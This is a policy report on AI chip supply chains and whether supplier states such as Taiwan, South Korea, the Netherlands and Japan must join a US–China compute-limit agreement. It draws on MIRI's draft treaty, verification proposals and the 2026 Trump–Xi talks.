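# Semiconductor supplier states and the order of steps in a US–China AI agreement

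## How AI chips are made and what a compute limit restricts

AI companies train and run their systems on specialised chips, and the amount of computing power a company has, its compute, largely determines how capable a system it can build. Some researchers have therefore proposed that the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agree to limit compute. However, most AI chips are manufactured outside both countries. American companies usually design them, but a Taiwanese company manufactures them, South Korean companies supply most of their memory, a Dutch company builds the machines that print their circuits, and Japanese companies make much of the material that goes into them. In this report, "supplier states" means Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, and the term implies nothing about Taiwan's legal status.

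The United States and China could agree on a compute limit first and bring in the supplier states afterwards, or the limit might fail unless some of those states take part from the start. Which is right depends a good deal on who controls each step in making a chip and on what the limit restricts.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs most AI chips. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* ranks five designers by the computing power they shipped in the last quarter of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million of these units, or 65.5% of the five companies' total. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and China's Huawei 132,000 (about 3%).

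None of the four American companies makes its own AI chips. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms, and for advanced chips that foundry is nearly always TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second in the same ranking with 5.9%, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, came third with 5.4%, according to 蘇 (2026) in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. These shares cover all kinds of chips, including those in televisions and phones, and TSMC's share is larger for AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a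 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at around 90%.

The processor then needs packaging, which means mounting it beside stacks of memory on a common base. TSMC does much of this work itself. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, also names ASE, another Taiwanese firm, as a leading packager.

The stacks are high-bandwidth memory (HBM), without which an AI processor runs far below its capacity. Three companies dominate the market. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% (the sum exceeds 100% because of rounding), according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). SK hynix had 58% one quarter earlier, and *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate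 by the research firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook it in the third quarter. The combined share of the two South Korean firms, SK hynix and Samsung, changed less, from 79% in the first quarter to 83% in the second.

Foundries and memory makers depend on lithography machines, which project a pattern of light onto a wafer's light-sensitive coating. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* describes the two types that matter. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and can make chips down to what the industry calls the 7-nanometre generation. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, for the 5-nanometre generation and below. The Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine, about 70 a year, and its only competitor in DUV immersion is Nikon of Japan. EUV lithography is therefore the clearest example of a chokepoint, a step that few firms can perform and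 that buyers cannot easily replace.

The EUV machines that ASML exports from the Netherlands contain American and German parts that nobody else can readily supply. ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego, with lasers from the German firm Trumpf. The laser hits droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to 220,000 degrees Celsius, and each source contains more than 450,000 parts. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to steer it through a vacuum with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss makes.

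Japan's role is spread across many smaller steps. PauseAI lists Shin-Etsu and Sumco among the main makers of silicon wafers, and JSR, Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo among the main makers of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating. Tokyo Electron sells the machines that apply the coating and develop it after exposure, along with other process tools. PauseAI describes the Japanese firms as dominant in photoresist but gives no figure. Japan's overall importance is harder to express in one number than Taiwan's or the Netherlands'.

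| Step | Main companies | Home | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States | About 97% of compute shipped by five designers, Q4 2025 |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | 72.5% of the foundry market, Q2 2026; about 90% of the most advanced processors |
| Memory (HBM) | SK hynix, Samsung | South Korea | 83% of revenue, Q2 2026 |
| EUV lithography | ASML, with Zeiss mirrors | Netherlands, Germany | 100% |
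| DUV immersion lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan | ASML dominant |
| Photoresist | JSR, Shin-Etsu, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan | Dominant |

Most of the finished chips leave the supplier states. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, estimate that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

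### Two kinds of compute limit

A compute limit can cap the size of a training run or the number of unmonitored chips anyone may hold. The MIRI draft, whose purpose is to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability, caps both.

The cap on training limits the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that computers perform in a training run. Scher and colleagues would prohibit new runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. They would cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. These limits are strict, given that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they count operations because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before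 training.

Under the cap on chips, any group of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Chips belong to one group if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if their owner networks them to work together on a task.

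The chip cap can enforce the training cap because a chip has a top speed. An outsider cannot easily tell how many operations a computer has performed, but inspectors can count chips. In the MIRI draft one H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, meaning that the chip uses 16 binary digits for each number. Sixteen of them therefore perform at most

16 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second.

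In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic, the rate is about 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second, and a run of 10^24 takes

10^24 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15) ≈ 1.26 × 10^8 seconds,

or about four years. Somebody who keeps just within the chip cap would need that long to break the training cap. With 1,000 H100s the same run takes 23 days, and with 100,000 it takes less than six hours.

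The four-year figure holds only at 16-bit precision. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 works twice as fast. Cheats could also shorten the time by pooling their chips. Ten groups with 16 chips each, secretly sharing one training run, would need less than five months at the 16-bit rate if they lost no time to slow connections. The draft forbids such pooling, but inspectors would have to discover it.

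Better algorithms weaken both caps. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. To hold capability at the same level, the chip cap would have to shrink at the same pace, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. This is why the draft also restricts research into algorithms. Without such a restriction, a compute limit would lose much of its effect within a few years, even if every supplier state had signed it.

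### Existing chips and new chips

An agreement has to deal with a stock, the chips that already exist, and with a flow, the chips that factories have yet to make. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the stock at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were in operation, since buyers need some months to install what they buy. The stock had tripled within the year. (These totals only approximate the MIRI unit. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit operations, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains, whereas Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent at 16 bits.)

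The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The five designers in Voronoi's ranking shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 2026 would add about 33 million, more than all earlier years combined.

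Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement cannot ignore old chips, even though new ones will soon outnumber them. The danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, and the arithmetic supports this. One per cent of the 2025 stock is 200,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^24 operations in under three hours if connected in a single network.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure that would cover both. Inspectors would establish once where the chips are, from declarations and visits or by watching the factories, and then monitor them with cameras or with devices on the chips that report their location. Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to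 watch, while a covert site may be hard to find and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

Finding the existing chips is largely a job for domestic authorities and intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reports Epoch AI's count of more than 60 very large data centres in July 2026, some still under construction, with a combined capacity equal to about 27% of the world's deployed compute. Much of the rest is presumably in smaller or less documented places, where searchers need the local government's help. The US or Chinese government fills that role for about four-fifths of the compute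 delivered since 2022.

Under the MIRI draft, monitoring of new chips would begin at the factories that make processors and HBM and continue through packaging, testing and assembly. Production of AI chips would stop wherever monitoring proved impossible. Outside China, most of these factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment, much of which comes from the Netherlands and Japan. Chip sales between member states would normally be approved, but each sale of equipment would need the governing body's specific consent. A country that bought the equipment and then left the agreement could keep making chips for many years, whereas an AI chip becomes obsolete within a few years.

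The United States and China could thus locate most of the stock on their own territory without help from the supplier states, but they do not directly control the flow.

### When a limit binds, and how a state can take part

A compute limit is binding if other states would detect anyone who exceeded it by a dangerous margin, signatory or not, in time to stop them. It can bind a country that never signed, if that country cannot obtain enough chips to exceed it. Even with a hundred signatories, a limit can fail if one factory ships chips that nobody records. The time available to stop a violation depends on how many chips have escaped monitoring. It is years for sixteen chips, a few weeks for a thousand, and hours for a hundred thousand.

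Whether a supplier state such as South Korea must join the agreement depends on what joining involves. In the lightest form, the state signs nothing with China and writes national export rules that match the limit. The Netherlands did something similar for American chip controls, as Dylan recounts. In 2023 it began to require licences for exports of ASML's most advanced DUV immersion machines, and in 2024 it extended the requirement to older models so that Dutch rules matched American ones. Export law can stop a shipment at the border, but it does not by itself give foreign inspectors access to a factory or cover chips that stay in the country, and a later government can rewrite it.

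A side agreement can allow inspections under a government that hasn't joined the main treaty. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

A full member would take on all the obligations in the MIRI draft, including declaring its chip clusters within 120 days, opening its chip factories to monitoring and refusing unauthorised sales to non-members. In return, it could keep and buy AI chips under supervision, which non-members could not do. For a state whose economy depends on selling chips, being able to sell to other members may be worth more than the right to own chips.

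A seat on the governing body gives a state power over the rules. The draft's Executive Council starts with only the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so either can veto a change to the thresholds. The council may also invite other states into its debates and show them sensitive information without giving them a vote. Scher and colleagues leave room for new members that have "specific leverage over AI development", which fits the Netherlands or South Korea reasonably well. But every new seat adds a veto, and they want few vetoes so that the rules can change as fast as the technology does.

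## The case for a US–China agreement first

Scher and colleagues want every country to join their agreement, but they expect the United States and China to sign first and put those two governments in charge of it. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the agreement should begin with these two because they are so far ahead of other countries in AI. The Executive Council might never have more than its two original members, even after other countries join.

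People who favour a US–China agreement first accept that the chips come from elsewhere, but they think a deal between Washington and Beijing is the quickest way to win everyone else's cooperation, including that of the supplier states.

### What the two governments would control

The Executive Council would set policy, adopt the budget and approve inspections at short notice. It would also appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips and review training runs. Either government could block decisions by the Council or the technical body, with one exception. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the thresholds for training runs and chip clusters. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

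Washington and Beijing would also have a say over individual projects in other countries. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in a week or two, and MIRI likens a cluster of that size to one a well-funded university laboratory might own. A Dutch university could therefore need American and Chinese permission for a fairly modest experiment.

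Ordinary members would have much less power. They could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on it. A member that disliked the result could leave with twelve months' notice, but during those months it would have to disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or send them to a place abroad that the Council approved. Most countries own little of either, but to leave, South Korea would have to give up much of the machinery in Samsung's and SK hynix's factories.

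Terms like these give a supplier state good reason to bargain before it joins, while it can still refuse. Scher and colleagues expect such bargaining, and they leave governments to settle the Council's membership according to the advantages each brings to the negotiation. South Korea or the Netherlands could ask for a seat as a condition of joining, and the Council would then grow larger than its designers prefer.

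### From a declaration to a treaty

Scher and colleagues describe six stages through which the two countries might reach the full agreement. They start with small steps because earlier arms control agreements developed that way, and because governments can take small steps before they are willing to accept large ones. They call the sequence "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

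| Stage | United States and China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration | Leaders renounce some uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals and elections; each country starts tracking chips | Interested governments begin talks |
| 2. Transparency | Senior officials open a secure channel; the two exchange confidential yearly reports on major AI systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance | Some disclose data centres and large models voluntarily |
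| 3. Limits | The two lead negotiations on the training ban and chip monitoring, and test ways to verify them | Some make safety commitments and invest in shared research |
| 4. Agreement | The full agreement takes effect | More states join, and members try to persuade the rest |
| 5. Preparation | Researchers and governments work on making superintelligence safe | The same |
| 6. Superintelligence | Governments put the solutions into practice | The same |

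A compute limit appears only in the third stage. Until then the two powers mostly exchange promises and information, which they can do without other countries' factories. The limit takes effect in the fourth stage, when other countries are already disclosing data centres and making commitments. In this scenario the United States and China negotiate first, but they don't run a compute limit alone for long. Scher and colleagues don't say which other countries would have to be taking part by then, and they name no supplier state in the first four stages.

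### Why start with two

Most frontier AI developers are American or Chinese, and neither government is likely to stop while the other continues. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years". On these figures, China's participation would add about a year and a half. No other country could give the United States as much additional time, because without China's participation a Chinese company would still catch up in around six months, at least while Chinese companies can get the chips to continue.

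The United States and China also distrust each other the most, and each has the intelligence services to check on the other. The draft relies on this by having each country run its own verification alongside the technical body's. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow worked in a similar way. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut their long-range arsenals, the two sides carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years.

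The comparison with nuclear treaties is only partly apt, because the United States and the Soviet Union built their own missiles, whereas American companies buy their AI chips from a Taiwanese manufacturer that could also sell to others. Scher and colleagues also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose five parties (the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy) all built their own battleships. If that treaty is the better model, an agreement on chips should include the places that make them.

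Speed is another argument for a small group. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each Council member supports a proposed change with a probability of 80% and that members decide independently. Two members then agree

0.8^2 = 64% of the time.

If the four supplier states also had seats, all six members would agree

0.8^6 ≈ 26% of the time.

Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would often side with Washington rather than decide independently, so the true loss would be smaller. It would still matter because algorithms keep improving, and a Council that failed to agree on most changes would soon be enforcing outdated thresholds.

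However, this argument counts against giving the supplier states seats and has little bearing on whether they should be members. South Korea could sign on the first day as an ordinary member, without a veto, and would not slow any later decision. But its participation would slow the negotiation, since one more government would have to accept the text. Scher and colleagues have reason to worry about such delay, because they expect that over time chips will spread, bottlenecks in the supply chain will loosen and verification will become harder.

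The case for starting with a US–China agreement also depends on the two powers' ability to bring in other states. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all of them, including reluctant ones. In a reply to critics, the MIRI Technical Governance Team lists the incentives. Members could use the coalition's monitored computing clusters for permitted work, and poorer members would get technical help and share the costs with richer ones. The founders would do much of the monitoring in the early years, when it is most expensive. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and chipmaking machines. Members would ban imports of their AI services and could add trade sanctions and visa bans. If a country tried to build superintelligence, the draft agreement would allow cyberattacks or military strikes on the project as a last resort.

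Most of these incentives are suited to countries that buy chips. A threat to withhold AI chips means little to Taiwan, which makes them. The United States and China can put more pressure on a supplier by threatening its sales, since most AI chips go to one of the two. A supplier state that refused to cooperate would risk losing most of its AI business, and Washington also has other ways to press its allies. This is probably the strongest argument for the bilateral-first order, because it applies to the supplier states in particular.

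The historical evidence for pressure is weaker. Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples of how the world treats countries that seek forbidden technology. But North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, as they acknowledge, and India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nuclear non-proliferation survived these four failures, but Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built outside the agreement as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so by their standard an AI agreement could not tolerate even one failure. Supplier states are easier to influence than North Korea, though, because they mainly want income from chips, and other governments can compensate them for losing it.

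### The two-year deadline

The estimate that makes China so important also implies a limit on how long a two-country deal could last by itself. Scher and colleagues derive the estimate from a comparison of different countries' models by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems. It is how long they think the next country would need to reach the point where the two leaders had stopped. They say it is unclear how long anyone would then need to build superintelligence, so the danger might take more than two years to arrive.

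A company in a third country might also catch up sooner, because it could start from a published model instead of from nothing. Developers have released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many powerful models, and nobody can recall them. The MIRI team also worries that researchers will move to countries outside the agreement. Few people can advance frontier AI, and a halt in the United States and China would leave many of them without their usual work.

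A shortage of chips would probably not hold the next developer back. Epoch AI's estimates imply that about 18% of the compute delivered since 2022 is outside the United States and China. If the same share applies to the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, other countries have about 3.6 million. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's cap, would take 100,000 H100s about 23 days at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation. Those 100,000 chips are less than 3% of the total in other countries. American companies own some of the chips in other countries, and the US government could order them to declare their foreign data centres. Inspectors would need the host governments' consent for the rest.

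If the next developer needs two years to catch up, its government could join about twenty months after the first signatures and still have all but the smallest clusters under monitoring in time. Under the draft's schedule for finding chips inside member states, inspectors would begin monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and every cluster above 100 within a hundred days. Finding all the clusters above 16 would take two years. Twenty months is a tight schedule for a treaty with foreign inspections, but it is possible if the United States and China press hard.

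All of this concerns existing chips. For new chips, the MIRI team's defence of the plan assumes that more than two countries sign. The team argues that partial adoption can work if the coalition controls the chips, the factories and the chipmaking equipment. It expects that outsiders would find it almost impossible to produce advanced AI hardware if the coalition includes China, the United States "and their close allies", and it names Taiwan and the Netherlands among the key players. A US–China deal alone would control far less of the supply chain. It could hold for a time without the supplier states' signatures, but the team's argument depends on their cooperation soon afterwards.

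### The talks of 2026

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. No public account of these meetings includes a proposal to limit compute.

The first meeting took place in Beijing in May. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides discussed working together on shared safety standards but signed nothing. The US trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up. Fudan University (2026) nevertheless credited the meeting with bringing AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. Specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, were less sure what the newly announced channels would achieve.

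Xi's visit to Washington in September produced written commitments, although each government published its own text. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's nearly identical wording beside the Chinese version. The main difference is the name of the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text still calls it AI. This difference is workable in a declaration, but a treaty that limits training runs would need common definitions.

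Neither passage on AI mentions chips or compute, nor does any other item on the Chinese list. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel. As of mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

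On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that through the dialogue Washington wanted the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models and alert each other to serious incidents, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. These plans included no commitment to slow AI development, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. Trump had said in September that the United States might lose its lead if it adopted new guardrails, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Beijing had dismissed an AI industry proposal to slow down as fearmongering, Stan writes.

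The third meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) is the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with energy and farm products. The leaders also discussed Taiwan, and Xinhua reports that Trump said the United States does not support its independence.

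A day later Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached a more specific agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the remark, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails. Xinhua's account mentions neither agreement.

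Chips remained a trade dispute throughout the year. Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in September, according to Stan. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips again shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes the leaders left unresolved.

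The two governments have carried out parts of the first two stages in the MIRI draft. Their statements on human control point towards the joint declaration in the first stage, though the leaders have not issued one together. Their incident channel resembles the secure line in the second. Washington and Beijing did this within a few months and without any other country, which supports starting with the two of them. But they can set up a hotline without any help from TSMC or ASML. They have not announced any exchange of data on chips or data centres, which they would need before they could negotiate a compute limit.

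## The case for including the supplier states from the start

The main reason to include Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan from the start is the factories that make most new chips. If Washington and Beijing exchanged full data on their chips and data centres, each would know roughly where the existing chips were, but neither would have inspectors in those factories.

Several authors make parts of this argument. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress without the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking machines. Shavit (2023) proposes a way to check rules on large training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* and concludes that no government could monitor the chip supply chain alone. Neither argues that the four supplier states must sign together with the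 United States and China, and neither estimates how fast chips would leak from a state that stayed out. The timing estimates below are inferences from production figures and from what a buyer can do with each product.

### Three separate tasks

A supplier state could help enforce a compute limit by refusing to sell chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement, letting inspectors monitor its factories, and preventing large training runs on its own territory.

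A government can refuse sales under its own export law, but it would have to change which countries that law targets. The controls the United States and its allies have introduced since 2022 target China. Under a US–China agreement, China would be a member, and the four supplier states would have to restrict sales to any country that stayed out, including friendly ones. Besides AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the MIRI draft would require members to seek authorisation before selling a non-member any other chip made on a 28-nanometre process or better. That includes phone processors, so the rule would cover much more than TSMC's AI business.

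Monitoring the factories determines how long inspectors have to search for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored data centre, inspectors need to search only once, when the agreement begins. Otherwise, they have to keep searching for as long as new chips can be diverted. Koopmanschap and Barten also find that searching is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. This is a good reason to have inspectors in the factories early, since a late start would leave them with more chips to find by the least reliable method.

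Preventing training inside the supplier states is a separate problem because export law doesn't apply to a chip that never leaves the country. The first article of the MIRI draft bars non-members from owning AI chips and from running chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Read literally, if South Korea stayed outside the agreement, this would make it an illegitimate owner of its own memory factories, and members would normally have to refuse it new machines. Members could either enforce the rule and damage their own supply of chips, or ignore it. The draft therefore assumes that the supplier states are members or have some equivalent arrangement.

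### How inspectors would monitor a factory

Article VI of the MIRI draft would have the technical body track new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, but it leaves the methods to an annex that governments would write later. Other work on verification describes what inspectors could do at each step.

They would start with a register of plants. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 that make the most advanced chips. Even fewer matter most, because most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which Scher and colleagues believe only two or three plants run.

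Inspectors would then work out what each plant can make. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for EUV machines, which show that a plant can make the latest chips. The number of lithography machines and the floor area limit how many chips the plant can produce. An inspector who knows that limit has reason to question a busy plant that declares low output.

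Inspectors could check the output itself by putting cameras on key machines, auditing inventories, interviewing staff and taking samples, sometimes of half-finished chips. Some production lines make both phone chips and AI chips, but inspectors could tell them apart because AI chips have far more memory attached and special circuits for multiplying matrices. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could begin in less than a year.

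After that, inspectors follow the chips. A plant sends each finished wafer to be cut into separate processors and packaged. Shavit proposes that every company along the way record what it receives and passes on, so that the most recent holder is responsible for any missing wafers. Each finished chip's unique number goes into a directory of owners. Shavit noted in 2023 that packaging plants were less concentrated than chip factories. That is less true of AI chips, because TSMC dominates the advanced packaging they need and, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, has no competitor of similar scale.

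Under the draft, anyone transferring AI chips between sites would have to give the technical body 14 days' notice and get its approval. Broken and defective chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. Without this rule, a factory could write off good chips as defective and sell them.

Inspectors would also need to know about new plants. Shavit suggests watching the supply of lithography equipment, which would involve the Netherlands and Japan. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible at present because it would be too large and complex. But secret factories would become easier to build if better algorithms made simpler chips dangerous.

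*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes adding production quotas to the tracking. Article VI similarly lets the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year to stop countries from stockpiling them. A cap would mainly restrict companies in Taiwan and South Korea, and their governments are unlikely to accept one set by Washington and Beijing alone.

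TSMC and SK hynix would also worry about their trade secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how nuclear inspectors dealt with similar fears. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Several states have accepted cameras near secret uranium centrifuges. Under an earlier missile treaty, inspectors stayed outside the factory and weighed or x-rayed the vehicles that left. Inspecting from outside would not be enough for chips, because nobody can tell what a chip does from the outside of its package.

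### Why the host government has to agree

Wasil and colleagues class factory inspections as "access-dependent", meaning they require the host's permission. Satellites can find a chip plant and customs records can show large shipments, but neither gives a count of the chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state acting alone can learn only general facts about another's activities, such as its investment in computing and power.

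A two-country treaty is poorly suited to inspecting factories in the supplier states. AMC Insights (2026) found that 95% of bilateral treaties in its data rely on the parties' own inspectors, while 47% of multilateral ones rely on an institution's. If the United States and China followed the usual bilateral pattern, they would send their own officials to inspect factories in countries that had not signed the treaty. Taiwan in particular would probably admit inspectors from an international body more readily than Chinese ones.

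How much access a state grants also matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has basic agreements with most countries, which mainly cover the nuclear sites they declare. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all built secret facilities under such agreements, and the agency failed to notice, according to Baker. In the 1990s it introduced an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit many more places, some at 24 hours' notice. But each state has to accept the protocol separately, and many took years. Washington and Beijing could face the same delay if they asked Seoul for access only after their agreement was running. Baker also found that the strongest nuclear verification systems began with narrow access and expanded, which suggests that inspections could start at a handful of plants.

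### 100,000 missing chips

Diverting a small share of chip production would be enough to break the training cap. At 50% utilisation, 100,000 diverted H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 5.6 hours. The four American designers in Voronoi's ranking shipped about 4.4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, nearly all made by TSMC. That is roughly 48,000 a day, so 100,000 was about two days' production. If shipments have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 100,000 is now less than one day's production, and somebody who diverted 1% of output would have that many in under three months.

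Diverted chips still need servers, electricity and cooling. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A single site holding all the diverted chips would therefore be hard to hide. But the owner could split the chips among a dozen or so smaller sites, and each site with 10,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about 56 hours without being connected to the others.

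A run of that size is not necessarily dangerous, since Scher and colleagues set the cap low on purpose. A run a hundred times larger would take one such site most of a year, so a cheat who wanted to finish sooner would need to link several. Harack and colleagues assume, deliberately pessimistically, that training across many sites will lose little efficiency. If they are right, satellites would be a weak defence against a leak, and the count at the factory would have to be accurate.

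### What each state could leak, and how soon

The four states make different things, and the damage from a leak would depend on which state it came from. The last column of the table gives rough estimates for a buyer outside the agreement.

| State | What could leak | What the buyer would also need | When it would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | AI processors, advanced packaging | Servers, power and usually a chip design | Months |
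| South Korea | HBM, some processors | Processors and packaging | Months, if the buyer has processors |
| Netherlands | EUV and DUV machines | A chip factory and experienced staff | Years |
| Japan | DUV machines, other tools, wafers, photoresist | A chip factory and experienced staff | Years |

Taiwan matters most, mainly because independent inspectors at TSMC could let China check American chip purchases at their source. Washington could get a fairly good count without Taiwan's help by requiring Nvidia and other American chip designers to report every chip they receive, but Beijing would have to trust that count. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Without Taiwan's consent, a limit could fail because one of its two founding countries never believed the count. The risk that TSMC might sell chips to a rogue state matters less.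 American companies own most of the designs that TSMC manufactures, so an outsider cannot simply order Nvidia's chips from it.

Other buyers also pose some risk. A company in a third country could design its own AI chip and have TSMC make it, or chips could disappear between the factory and the data centre. Either would become dangerous within months of delivery, once the buyer had installed enough chips.

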